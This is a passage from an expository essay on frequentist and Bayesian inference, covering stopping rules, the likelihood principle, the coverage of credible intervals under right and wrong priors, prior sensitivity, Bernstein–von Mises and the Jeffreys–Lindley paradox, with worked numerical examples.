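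Relevant subsets can also be hard to find. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) looks for them in a method for combining measurements with shared errors. Sets defined by a single cut-off on how much the measurements disagree do not meet the strict definition throughout the problem, but a set that includes both extremely small and very large disagreements does, to a first approximation.

### Two instruments and a coin

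The best-known argument for taking such features into account is in Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). In his example, a random device is equally likely to draw an observation from a population with a large spread or one with a small spread. Both have the same average θ, and the statistician knows which one was used. Later writers usually describe the populations as two measuring instruments.

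Suppose the coarse instrument has a standard deviation of 10 and the fine one a standard deviation of 1, and a laboratory tests whether θ is 0 or a positive value near 10. The obvious test rejects 0 when the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above it, whichever instrument the laboratory used. The Type I error rate is then 5 per cent for each instrument. But the test with the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real effect, is very nearly the following:

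- with the coarse instrument, reject if the reading exceeds 12.8, which is 1.28 standard deviations
- with the fine instrument, reject if it exceeds 5, which is 5 standard deviations

The test's Type I error rate is 10 per cent with the coarse instrument and practically zero with the fine one, or 5 per cent on average. If θ is 10, it detects the effect about 69 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the obvious test. It gains power by allowing more errors with the coarse instrument, since the fine one can detect the effect with almost no errors.

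A laboratory that cares only about its long-run totals might accept this. But someone with a reading from the coarse instrument would be quoting a 5 per cent error rate for a test that errs 10 per cent of the time on that instrument. The justification would be that the coin might have chosen the other instrument. Cox wrote that the averaged test "is surely no good" if the aim is to learn from the data at hand.

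Cox's remedy is to calculate error rates only over data that match the actual data in every feature that carries no information about θ. Fisher called such a feature an ancillary statistic. Examples are the choice of instrument and, in the submarine problem, the distance between the bubbles. In that problem, the remedy rules out the interval between the bubbles as a 50 per cent interval but allows the middle half of the possible positions, without requiring a prior.

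Conditioning on an ancillary statistic does not always give a unique answer. *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024) describes a problem due to Debabrata Basu, in which the data are pairs of numbers, x and y, each with a known normal distribution, and the unknown is the correlation between them. Neither the x values alone nor the y values alone carry information about the correlation, but conditioning on the x values suggests one estimate and conditioning on the y values suggests another. In Cousins's problem there is no ancillary statistic at all, yet Paula still wins. Cousins concludes that no general method produces intervals with good coverage both overall and in every recognizable subset.

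### A stopping plan that leaves no trace in the data

The informative feature is visible to anyone in the submarine and two-instrument examples, but stopping rules are difficult because it is hidden.

Suppose researchers test a treatment that has no effect. They analyse the results at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5 per cent level, and stop as soon as they find a significant difference. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their chance of a false positive as 14.2 per cent, based on calculations that Peter Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. This is lower than the figure of about 23 per cent for five independent tests because successive analyses share most of their data. The chance of a false positive rises to 37.4 per cent with 100 analyses and 53.0 per cent with 1,000.

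In the standard case, a 95 per cent interval excludes zero exactly when the test rejects zero. Under this plan, the final interval therefore misses a true value of zero about 14 per cent of the time, so its coverage there is about 86 per cent.

A trial that stops at its second look, after 400 patients, may have the same data as a trial that planned 400 patients from the start. Both would publish the same interval, but the two procedures have different error rates because the two teams would have responded differently to other results.

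Berger gives an example in which this leads to an absurd conclusion. A scientist brings 100 observations whose average is 2 standard errors from zero, just enough for significance at the 5 per cent level. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an average.) When asked why the experiment stopped there, the scientist says that another 100 observations would have followed if the first batch had shown nothing. Planning two tests raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors, so the result is not significant. The scientist collects the second batch and reaches 2.2, but then reveals a plan to collect a third if the second had failed and a grant was renewed. The classical statistician must now find out whether the grant will be renewed before deciding whether the existing data are significant.

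The standard remedy is to plan the interim analyses in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each one. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that explained this to doctors. McPherson showed that testing ten times at the 5 per cent level raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20 per cent, and that a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each test brings it back to 5 per cent. He also insisted that the protocol should state the number and timing of the tests. Drug regulators later endorsed such designs, but Gluud and Thorlund report that many trials still handle interim analyses loosely.

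If researchers register their plan before the first patient enrols, an outsider can compare it with what they did. This would resolve most of the difficulty in Berger's story, because a registered plan would have specified the number of batches. But much research has no registered plan, so the reader has to rely on the researchers' word.

### The likelihood principle

Some statisticians draw a more radical conclusion, that the plan should not matter. In another of Berger's examples, two scientists watch a student record 9 successes and 3 failures, and both want to know whether the success rate θ is above one half. One had planned to stop after 12 observations, the other after 3 failures. If θ is one half, the probability of at least 9 successes is about 7 per cent under the first plan and 3 per cent under the second. Only the second scientist can claim significance at the 5 per cent level,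 although they have the same data. The likelihoods are

- 12 observations: 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³
- 3 failures: 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The first is four times the second at every value of θ. According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same information about θ, so the scientists should agree. Bayesians with the same prior will agree, because a constant factor does not affect the posterior.

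In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others that most frequentists accepted. Under the conditionality principle, which Cox's example illustrates, when a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence comes only from the one performed. Under the sufficiency principle, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about θ carries all the evidence about θ.

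If a coin toss had chosen between the two scientists' plans, 9 successes under one plan and 9 under the other would be two outcomes of a single experiment. Their likelihoods are proportional, so a sufficient statistic can treat them as the same outcome, and by the sufficiency principle they are equal evidence. By the conditionality principle, each is the same evidence as it would have been without the coin. The two scientists therefore have equal evidence, and that evidence cannot depend on their error rates, which differ.

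The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes Birnbaum's proof in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). She mainly objects that the sufficient summary drops the record of which experiment produced the data, although conditionality requires a statistician to keep it. In a published comment, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Bjørnstad (2014) found no new clarification in her criticism. Another commenter under that title argued that Mayo had confused Birnbaum's principle with Cox's weaker one, while a third accepted her reasoning.

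A statistician can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the premises, and has a strong reason to do so. A researcher who keeps sampling until the usual confidence interval excludes zero will eventually succeed, even if the true value is zero. With a flat prior, the credible interval is identical to that confidence interval, and under the likelihood principle there is no reason to discount the result.

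The principle does make results easier for outsiders to check. A referee can recompute a likelihood or a posterior from the data and the stated assumptions, but recomputing an error rate also requires knowing what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. An error rate can therefore depend on unrecorded intentions, even though frequentists often object that priors are subjective.

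Mayo replies that the intention matters because it affects how well the data have tested the claim. In *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2021), Mayo uses the term "error statistical" for approaches that judge an inference by the error probability of the method behind it. Their central idea is that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Researchers who look at their data five times have a 14 per cent chance of finding an effect when none exists, so their positive finding has passed a less severe test than the same numbers from a single planned analysis.

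This gives error rates a meaning for the case at hand, beyond Neyman's long run. It does not settle which repetitions to count, since in the submarine example the answer is sensible only after conditioning on the distance between the bubbles. The referee also still needs to know the sampling plan. Some newer methods remove that need by guaranteeing an error rate under any stopping rule, but their intervals are wider.

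## What a credible interval guarantees when its prior is right and when it is wrong

A short proof shows that 95 per cent of a Bayesian's 95 per cent credible intervals contain the true value of θ, provided that the true values have the distribution that the statistician uses as a prior. A referee who recomputes a posterior from the data and the stated assumptions checks the arithmetic but not this coverage.

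### The proof

Suppose a statistician works through a long series of problems. In each one, θ comes at random from the prior, and the data then arise from the sampling model for that θ. Put all the problems with the same data x into one group. By Bayes' rule, the values of θ within the group follow the posterior for x. The credible interval C(x) holds 95 per cent of that posterior by construction, so it contains θ in 95 per cent of the group's problems. The same is true of every other group, and therefore of the whole series:

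P(C(X) contains θ) = Σ P(X = x) × P(C(x) contains θ | X = x) = Σ P(X = x) × 0.95 = 0.95.

Each sum runs over all possible data, and becomes an integral for a continuous reading.

A credible interval has prior-averaged validity, meaning that it covers θ at the stated level on average over values of θ drawn from its prior. Neyman's construction instead gives repeated-sampling validity, which is coverage at or above the stated level for every value of θ.

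The Bayesian guarantee is the stronger of the two in one respect. If Peter used the right prior, the success rate is 95 per cent for every possible set of data, so Paula would have no profitable bet in Cousins's game. However, the guarantee averages over θ, and the success rate can differ greatly from one value of θ to another.

### Coverage at a fixed θ

In the running example, the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39. The reading is x = θ + e, where e is the instrument's error. The interval contains θ when x/2 is within 1.39 of θ, or equivalently when e − θ lies between −2.77 and 2.77. If θ comes from the prior, e − θ is normal with standard deviation √2, or 1.41. Since 2.77 is 1.96 standard deviations, coverage is 95 per cent, which agrees with the proof.

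Now hold θ fixed, so that only e varies. With Φ for the normal distribution function, meaning the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number,

coverage at θ = Φ(2.77 + θ) − Φ(θ − 2.77).

| True value θ | Coverage of the 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Coverage is at least 95 per cent when θ is within 1.13 of zero, as about 74 per cent of values drawn from the prior are. It is lower for values further out, but averages 95 per cent over the prior. At θ = 5, a typical reading of 5 gives an interval from 1.11 to 3.89, which misses θ because the prior moves the interval's centre halfway to zero.

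The credible interval is 29 per cent shorter than the confidence interval, with a width of 2.77 against 3.92. If the true value is 5, the credible interval will nearly always miss it. Someone who trusts the prior will see little risk of this, since the prior gives values above 5 a probability of about three in ten million.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a programmer who writes software to compute 95 per cent intervals for a physical constant, then tests it by fixing the constant and simulating data. If only about 1 per cent of the intervals contained the constant, the programmer would suspect a bug. A Bayesian would explain that the test should have drawn a new constant from the prior each time. The post calls this a strange thing to tell an engineer who wants a sensible upper or lower bound. It is strange only because the engineer has one constant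 in mind. Someone weighing thousands of different parts in a factory would find the Bayesian test natural.

### When the true values are more spread out than the prior

The factory's prior can still be wrong. Suppose the true values are normal around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while the analyst assumes 1. Then e − θ has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so 2.77 is only 1.24 standard deviations and coverage falls from 95 to 78.5 per cent. Overestimating the spread is less harmful. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, coverage is 98.7 per cent and the intervals are merely wider than necessary.

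The prior can also reverse the answer to a practical question. Suppose someone must act if θ exceeds 2, and the reading is 3. With the prior above, the posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, and the probability that θ exceeds 2 is 24 per cent. With a flat prior, the same reading gives a posterior with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the probability is 84 per cent.

The subjective Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley thought it was a mistake to treat the flat prior as neutral. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) considers an unknown positive whole number, with every value equally probable. Divide the numbers into sets of two odd numbers and one even, such as (1, 3, 2), (5, 7, 4) and (9, 11, 6). Whichever set contains the unknown number, the probability that it is even is one third, so it should be one third overall. But the numbers can just as easily be divided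 into sets of two even numbers and one odd, and then the answer is two thirds. A flat prior over an unlimited range cannot have a total probability of 1, so it is not a distribution from which θ could be drawn, and the proof above does not apply to it. In the running example the flat prior does give 95 per cent coverage at every θ, but this result depends on the sampling model and needs its own proof.

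### What an outsider can verify

These figures support a common complaint that the Bayesian's 95 per cent cannot be checked because it depends on a prior. Anyone can recompute the posterior, but to test the 95 per cent as a frequency, an outsider also has to know how the true values are distributed.

Among 1,000 independent 95% confidence intervals, about 950 should contain the true value, whatever the true values are. For the credible intervals of the running example, the expected count is 950 if the values of θ have a standard deviation of 1, 785 if it is 2, and 13 if θ is 5 every time. A count of 785 is therefore strong evidence against the prior as a description of those 1,000 cases. But a count of 950 doesn't show that the prior is right, because the expected count would also be 950 if every θ were 1.13.

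The complaint is right that, before the true values are known, a reader who knows nothing about θ can say what success rate to expect from the method behind a confidence interval but not from the method behind a credible interval. It has less force once the true values are known, because an outsider can then check whether they look like draws from the prior.

### Validity as coherence

Subjective Bayesians, who treat every probability as someone's degree of belief, think the complaint rests on a misunderstanding of what a probability is for. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage held that a person's probabilities need to be coherent, meaning that no one can turn them into a set of bets that is certain to lose that person money. Someone who will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not,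 has paid £1.20 for a certain return of £1. Bettors call this a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that a person can rule one out only by following the rules of probability.

He also had an argument without bets. Suppose people state a number for each event and receive the same squared penalty as Lee's forecasters. Stating 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain gives a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather, while stating 0.5 for each gives 0.50. For any incoherent set of numbers, some coherent set has a smaller total penalty whatever happens.

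An example from Lindley shows how coherence constrains an analysis of data. Let B be a statement about the parameter, such as "the drug works", and A a statement about data, such as "the trial succeeds". Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.7 if B is true and 0.4 if B is false, and would give B a probability of 0.5 after seeing A. These three numbers imply that B had a probability of 0.36 beforehand and should drop to 0.22 if A turns out false. If the person intended to give B a probability of 0.3 in that case, at least one of the four numbers has to change.

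Coherence constrains a person's probabilities, and an outsider can check it by hand, but it relates those probabilities to each other and not to the world. The analyst who says 24 per cent and the analyst who says 84 per cent may both be coherent. Strictly, the second is not if the prior is flat, but a very wide normal prior gives practically the same 84 per cent. We can compare the two analysts using de Finetti's penalty, but only after someone learns whether θ exceeds 2.

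Lindley still accepted outside checks on an analysis. Because a parameter usually stays unknown, Lindley recommended judging an analysis by the probabilities it gives to future observations, which will eventually be seen, and scoring them as meteorologists score forecasts of rain. A forecaster who predicted rain on 5 per cent of days when it rained on 20 per cent "would not be highly esteemed". Lindley aimed that remark at significance tests, because few people had investigated how often hypotheses rejected at the 5 per cent level turned out to be true. It applies equally to a Bayesian whose 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 78 per cent of the time.

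Other Bayesians, including Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau in *Error Rate Schmerror Rate* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, argue that the long-run rate is the less useful number. In their example, ten people at a convention are asked whether the rooms are too hot or too cold, and nine say too cold. These answers are 9.3 times more probable under the hypothesis that every proportion of "too cold" answers is equally likely than under the hypothesis that the proportion is one half. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the probability that the proportion is one half falls to 10 per cent. Wagenmakers and Gronau call this the probability of error for someone who rejects the one-half hypothesis, and prefer it to an average over imaginary data sets.

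It answers the question people usually want answered. But they acknowledge that the 10 per cent depends on starting from even odds. Someone who started 90 per cent sure that the temperature was right would end up 49 per cent sure after the same ten answers. They also agree that a Bayesian planning an experiment should average over the data that might occur, and can then calculate an error rate like anyone else.

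### Validity as calibration

The Canadian statistician Donald Fraser drew the opposite conclusion in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011). He calls it "misrepresentation" to present a statement as a probability when it may lack even approximate coverage, and says that other sciences would treat such false claims as a serious matter. Bayes' rule combines two distributions, the prior and the model for the data, to produce the posterior. Fraser argues that if the prior is a mathematical convenience that describes nothing real, the results are not probabilities.

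One of Fraser's examples, like Cousins's problem, involves a quantity θ that cannot be negative and is measured with normal error, but here the physicists want a lower limit that θ exceeds with 90 per cent probability. With a flat prior over all values from 0 up, the posterior puts no probability below 0, so the 90 per cent lower limit is always above 0. If θ is in fact 0, because the particle they are looking for does not exist, the statement "θ is above this limit" is false every time. Coverage is about 33 per cent at θ = 0.1, 84 per cent at 0.5 and 89 per cent at 1. It is below 90 per cent at every θ, so its average over any true distribution of θ is also below 90 per cent.

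A Bayesian can reply that a physicist who thinks the particle may not exist should give θ = 0 a probability of its own, and that the flat prior was never anyone's real opinion. This answers the example well, but it also concedes that a prior chosen for convenience needs examination before anyone relies on the probabilities it yields, which is most of what Fraser wanted. Fraser accepted a prior that describes a known source of θ and regarded it as part of the model. For personal priors, Fraser recommended reporting the opinion alongside the analysis of the data without combining the two. In a published reply, *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011), a Bayesian strongly objected to the suggestion that the Bayesian approach had a history of misdirection, and called it the more complete and elegant framework. This defends the framework but does not change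 the coverage figures.

Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, agreed with Fraser completely and added more extreme cases. When statisticians estimate an entire distribution instead of a single number, the usual Bayesian method can have a worst-case coverage of zero, while a simple frequentist band has guaranteed coverage. Wasserman (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, described a meeting with particle physicists who wanted intervals with guaranteed coverage. Later experiments will measure many of their quantities very precisely, which will show how many of the old intervals were right. Wasserman wrote that "being internally coherent will be of little consolation" to physicists if most of the intervals turn out to be wrong.

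Wasserman also argued that if a Bayesian method behaves well in repeated use, one might as well use the frequentist method, and if it behaves badly, one should not use it. The credible interval in the running example behaves well for some values of θ and badly for others. It is 29 per cent shorter than the confidence interval and covers at least as well when θ is near zero, but its coverage is very poor when θ is 3. Whether to prefer it depends on how often θ is near 3, which Wasserman's argument does not consider.

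### Bayes to infer, frequency to evaluate

A third group of statisticians thinks the two schools do different jobs. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that applied Bayesians should include frequency calculations among their tools, rather than settling on one model and prior and relying on Bayes' theorem for everything else. In a 2005 address to the American Statistical Association, published as *Calibrated Bayes*, Roderick Little recommended a compromise built on the work of Rubin and George Box. Little's motive was partly practical, since the lack of an agreed basis for inference hurts the standing of statistics in industry, science and government.

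Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, credits Rubin with the point that Bayesian statistics is a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics a framework for evaluating them. Averaged over the assumed prior and data model, 95 per cent credible intervals automatically contain the true parameter value θ 95 per cent of the time, so this check is uninformative. Informative evaluations instead assume a particular reasonable value of θ, a distribution of θ other than the prior, or a different model for the data. Gelman considers frequentist evaluation the only way to compare methods.

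The two sets of figures above, for a fixed θ and for a population with twice the assumed spread, are evaluations of this kind. They show where the credible interval has good coverage, and the user then judges whether the values where coverage is poor are plausible. Gelman does not ask for protection at every conceivable θ, and objects to methods that guard against situations that hardly ever arise, such as every effect in a study being exactly zero. So Gelman and Fraser can look at the same coverage table and disagree about which rows matter. Choosing the rows takes some knowledge of θ, which amounts to a rough prior. But agreeing that θ might be 3 is much easier than agreeing on a whole distribution.

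Frequentist evaluations also remain relevant when the prior is a careful one because, according to *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, every idealisation, including the Bayesian one, oversimplifies. In some hard problems, the Bayesian and frequentist aims conflict. A commenter on Gelman's post observes that there may be no Bayesian method with the desired frequentist properties, so the practitioner has to choose between them.

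### Yudkowsky against Steinhardt

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this sharply on LessWrong in 2014. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt wrote that he would rather spend time on matching reality than on internal consistency. For example, a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars does not stop to check that no subset of the trades loses money.

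Steinhardt also responded to the complete class theorem, which Bayesians often cite. Roughly, it states that for any decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well whatever the truth is. The theorem does not identify which prior to use, and a rule can be terrible even if no other rule beats it everywhere. For example, always estimating 0 is the Bayesian answer for a prior that puts all its probability on 0, and no other rule beats it everywhere because none can do better when θ is 0.

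Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesian reasoning is a background theory of what makes any method work, not a box of tools. He argued that a system that permits Dutch books must give some wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and "well-calibrated prior knowledge". With a well-calibrated prior, the proof at the start of this section applies, and Steinhardt would have little to complain about. Steinhardt, however, was asking what someone should do without such a prior. Yudkowsky's argument may well describe the ideal reasoner, but it does not help a person who has a reading of 3 and no idea how values of θ are distributed.

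Yudkowsky's worry about frequency guarantees came from AI safety, where a system's good record may stop predicting its behavior once its abilities or circumstances change. Steinhardt answered that without assumptions nobody can rule out a world that has behaved normally until now and then changes, and that a Bayesian merely gives such worlds a low prior probability. Both points are sound. A record of past successes supports the next statement only if the next case resembles the earlier ones.

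Steinhardt also asked what weaker assumption explains why Bayesian methods often work well, since their guarantee seems to rest on the assumption that the data came from the prior, which is rarely true. The running example suggests part of an answer. Average coverage there stays above 95 per cent for any normal population centred on 0 whose spread is smaller than the prior's, so in this case the true values do not have to follow the prior.

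### Reporting the likelihood

If the prior causes the trouble, researchers could leave it out of their reports. In *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, Yudkowsky argues that scientific papers should publish raw data and likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under competing hypotheses, rather than posteriors. Fraser, from the frequentist side, gives nearly the same advice when he recommends keeping opinions separate from the analysis of the data.

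Publishing the likelihood works well in the running example, because readers can multiply it by whatever prior they hold, and then by the likelihood of any independent reading from a second laboratory. Yudkowsky also reports a simulation in which a researcher flips a fair coin up to 500 times and stops at the first significant result. About 30 per cent of the runs reached significance at the 5 per cent level. When the rule was to stop once the data were 20 times more probable under a coin with a 55 per cent bias than under a fair one, only 3.2 per cent of the runs gave a false positive. This is good evidence for likelihood ratios, and it is a frequentist evaluation because it measures how often each rule errs over repeated runs.

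Steinhardt objects to sharing likelihood ratios because there are generally infinitely many of them. A formula solves this when there is one parameter, but not when nobody can list the hypotheses. Ratios between ranges of θ also depend on the prior, which supplies the weights for averaging the likelihood over each range. With a reading of 3, the data favour "θ is above 2" over "θ is at most 2" by a factor of about 14 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, 11 if it is 2 and 7 if it is 10. A likelihood also provides no probability, such as 95 per cent, that anyone can check. Each reader who adds a prior makes a new claim and has to defend it.

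### Varying the prior

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with several priors to see how much the conclusion changes. Lindley recommended it for every part of a model, to find out which assumptions matter and drop the rest. The table does this for the reading of 3, with normal priors centred on 0. The last column gives the average coverage of each rule if the true values have a standard deviation of 2.

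| Standard deviation of the prior | 95 per cent credible interval | Probability that θ exceeds 2 | Coverage if the true standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.28 to 1.48 | 0.1% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 24% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 0.65 to 4.15 | 67% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.96 to 4.81 | 82% | 95% |
| Flat | 1.04 to 4.96 | 84% | 95% |

The statisticians Norman Matloff and Frank Harrell debated such exercises on X in March 2025. In the transcript, *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, another participant points out that Bayesians can check the impact of different priors. Matloff answers that showing a prior's impact is far from showing validity. He argues that if every prior gives about the same result, the analyst has returned to the frequentist answer, and if the results differ, "then which one is correct?"

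We cannot answer that from the table. It does show that a single reading of 3 does not settle whether θ exceeds 2, so anyone who quotes only one of the five probabilities is mostly reporting the prior. The other participant thought it healthy for a range of answers to reflect a range of expert opinion. Matloff did not object to publishing several experts' opinions, but said that the medical literature does not do this.

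The last column also shows that a prior that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. The wide prior makes the interval longer than necessary but hardly lowers average coverage, while the narrow one makes the interval short and often wrong. A cautious analyst therefore errs on the wide side, though this protects only average coverage. Near a reading of 3, the flat-prior interval can still contain θ just 74 per cent of the time. With many readings of the same θ, most of the rows would converge and the choice of prior would matter less.

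### Checking the prior against data

A prior and a sampling model together imply a distribution for the readings, so the readings can be used to test them even if nobody ever learns a true value. In the running example, the readings should have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the readings is instead 4 + 1 = 5. A 5 per cent test based on the sum of squares of readings on 20 different objects would then reject the prior about nine times in ten. With one reading, the corresponding test would reject it only about one time in five.

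A failure does not show which assumption is wrong. The readings would also have a variance of 5 if the prior were right and the instrument's errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The credible interval's coverage would again be 78.5 per cent, but the remedy would be to recalibrate the instrument. An outsider can distinguish the two explanations by measuring one object repeatedly, because the spread of those readings comes only from the instrument.

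Lindley had a more basic reservation about Box's methods for testing a model without naming an alternative. He argued that people have no reason to reject a model until they have a better one. In practice the two approaches are compatible, because a variance of 5 where the model implies 2 prompts an analyst to look for a better model.

### The frequentist's assumptions

Bayesians often answer that the frequentist's model is an assumption too. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, imagined the frequentist asking "where did you get that prior?" and the Bayesian answering "where did you get that sample space?" The sample space is the set of all data that might have occurred, and a confidence level is an average over it. A statistician who analyses 50 plants usually imagines repetitions with 50 plants each, even if the scientist began with 60 and lost ten. Lindley concluded that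 the prior and the sample space are both partly arbitrary. He did not dismiss the question about priors, though, and in a 2000 paper he called it "not a silly gibe".

Lindley also regarded the sampling model as subjective, since two statisticians may choose different models for the same data. In his view, people agree on a model more readily than on a prior only because there is usually more public information about data than about parameters. Matloff argues that models and priors differ in kind, because data can confirm that a variable is roughly normal but cannot confirm a feeling. Harrell replies that confirming normality takes a surprisingly large sample, and calls the objectivity of frequentist methods an old illusion.

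Harrell is right that the sampling model often goes unchecked, and a wrong one does no less harm than a bad prior. If the instrument's error is twice what the model assumes, the confidence interval's coverage falls to 67 per cent. But the Bayesian still makes all the frequentist's assumptions and adds a prior. Some frequentist guarantees also need no model of the data. Steinhardt's example is a method for betting on horses after seeing how other people bet. Over enough races, it does almost as well as the best of those bettors, however the races turn out. The guarantee is only relative to the other bettors, so if they all bet badly, the method does badly too.

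Relying on a prior is a bigger drawback when no one can check it. Neyman's clinic could test a prior against its patient records, and a drug company can defend one to a regulator with results from earlier trials. The officials behind Neyman's farm survey could check how they took the sample, but they could not test a prior.

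## When more data removes the influence of the prior, and when it does not

Bayesians often answer doubts about a prior by saying that enough data will make it irrelevant. This is a theorem for models with a few parameters, but the prior can keep its influence when it puts a lump of probability on a single value, such as "no effect", or when the model has a very large number of parameters.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

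Suppose the instrument of the running example takes n readings of the same object. Their average x̄ has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With the prior used so far, the posterior is normal with mean n x̄/(n + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(n + 1), so the prior counts as one extra reading of 0. If θ is 5, that extra reading pulls the centre of the interval towards 0 by 5/(n + 1) on average. The pull shrinks faster than the interval does:

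| Readings | Average pull towards 0 | Half-width of the 95 per cent credible interval | Coverage at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.195 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.062 | 95% |

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to other models. Write θ₀ for the true value and θ̂ for the value at which the likelihood is highest. The Fisher information I measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ₀ from nearby values. It is 1 for the instrument, and 1/(p(1 − p)) for a coin that lands heads with probability p. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI), in the sense that the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every set of values. The main conditions are:

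- the observations are independent and come from a smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters
- the model is correct, and enough data can tell the true value from any other
- the prior has a continuous density that is above zero around the true value

Over repeated samples, θ̂ varies around θ₀ with almost the same normal distribution, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of θ₀ about 95 per cent of the time. Whenever it does, the credible interval contains θ₀. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, concludes that in such models Bayesians and frequentists can use each other's intervals.

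The theorem treats θ as fixed while n grows, so no single n guarantees coverage near 95 per cent for every θ. With 1,000 readings, coverage is 95 per cent at θ = 5 but only 50 per cent at θ = 62, and it falls towards zero as θ moves further from 0. How many readings are enough also depends on the prior. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as 100 readings of 0, and coverage at θ = 5 then takes a million readings to reach 92 per cent, compared with 100 readings under the wider prior. More data also does not correct a wrong model. If the instrument's errors are twice as large as the analyst assumes, coverage settles at 67 per cent, the same as for the confidence interval.

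### Merging of opinions

A subjective Bayesian may not accept that there is a true θ to converge on, but a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 does not require one. Suppose two people start with different priors and watch the same data. If they agree on which events have probability zero, both should be certain that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will tend to zero as the data accumulate.

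The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave to the data so far. If the people agree on what is possible, this ratio converges to a finite limit above zero. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, new data barely favour one person's predictions over the other's, so the predictions must be nearly the same.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin. A sceptic initially puts the probability of heads at 1/9 and an optimist at 8/9. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin with a 65 per cent chance of heads, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. The largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree about finer questions such as the exact long-run share of heads.

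More data may not bring two people to agreement if they disagree about what is possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while another spreads a smooth prior over all possible values of the probability of heads. The first gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half, and the second gives it probability 0. No number of tosses will change either probability.

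The theorem also concerns only what the two people expect. It does not cover the simulated coin, because smooth priors give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 65 per cent. QuantEcon derives the agreement there from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that, under mild conditions, a prior leads to the truth, whatever the truth is, if and only if everyone with a different prior is sure of eventually making nearly the same predictions as its holder. Subjective Bayesians therefore have their own reason to care whether a prior leads to the truth.

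### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A prior with a lump of probability at one value violates the condition that the density be continuous, and it can keep its influence in very large samples even with only one parameter. The best-known case is the paradox named after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a treatment has any effect θ. They average 10,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 and get 0.025, which is z = 2.5 standard errors from zero. If there were no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur only 1.2 per cent of the time, so a test at the 5 per cent level rejects "no effect". A Bayesian gives "no effect" a probability of one half, and spreads the other half over a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ, its width. After the data,

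odds in favour of no effect = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)).

With a width of 1, the odds are about 4.4 to 1 in favour of no effect. With a width of 0.1, they are about 2.2 to 1 in favour of an effect.

The formula compares the probability density of the observed average, 0.025, under each hypothesis. Under "no effect", the average should be within about 0.02 of zero, and the density at 0.025 is 1.75. Under a prior of width 1, the average could easily have been anywhere between −2 and 2, so the density at 0.025 is only 0.40. The observed average therefore fits "no effect" better.

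The conflict with the test grows with the sample size. If z stays at 2.5 and the prior's width at 1, the odds are 2.2 to 1 for an effect with 100 readings, but 44 to 1 against an effect with a million. The odds still reach the right answer eventually, because z grows with the sample size when the effect is real. If θ is 0.025, 40,000 readings typically give a z of about 5, and the odds for an effect are over 1,300 to 1.

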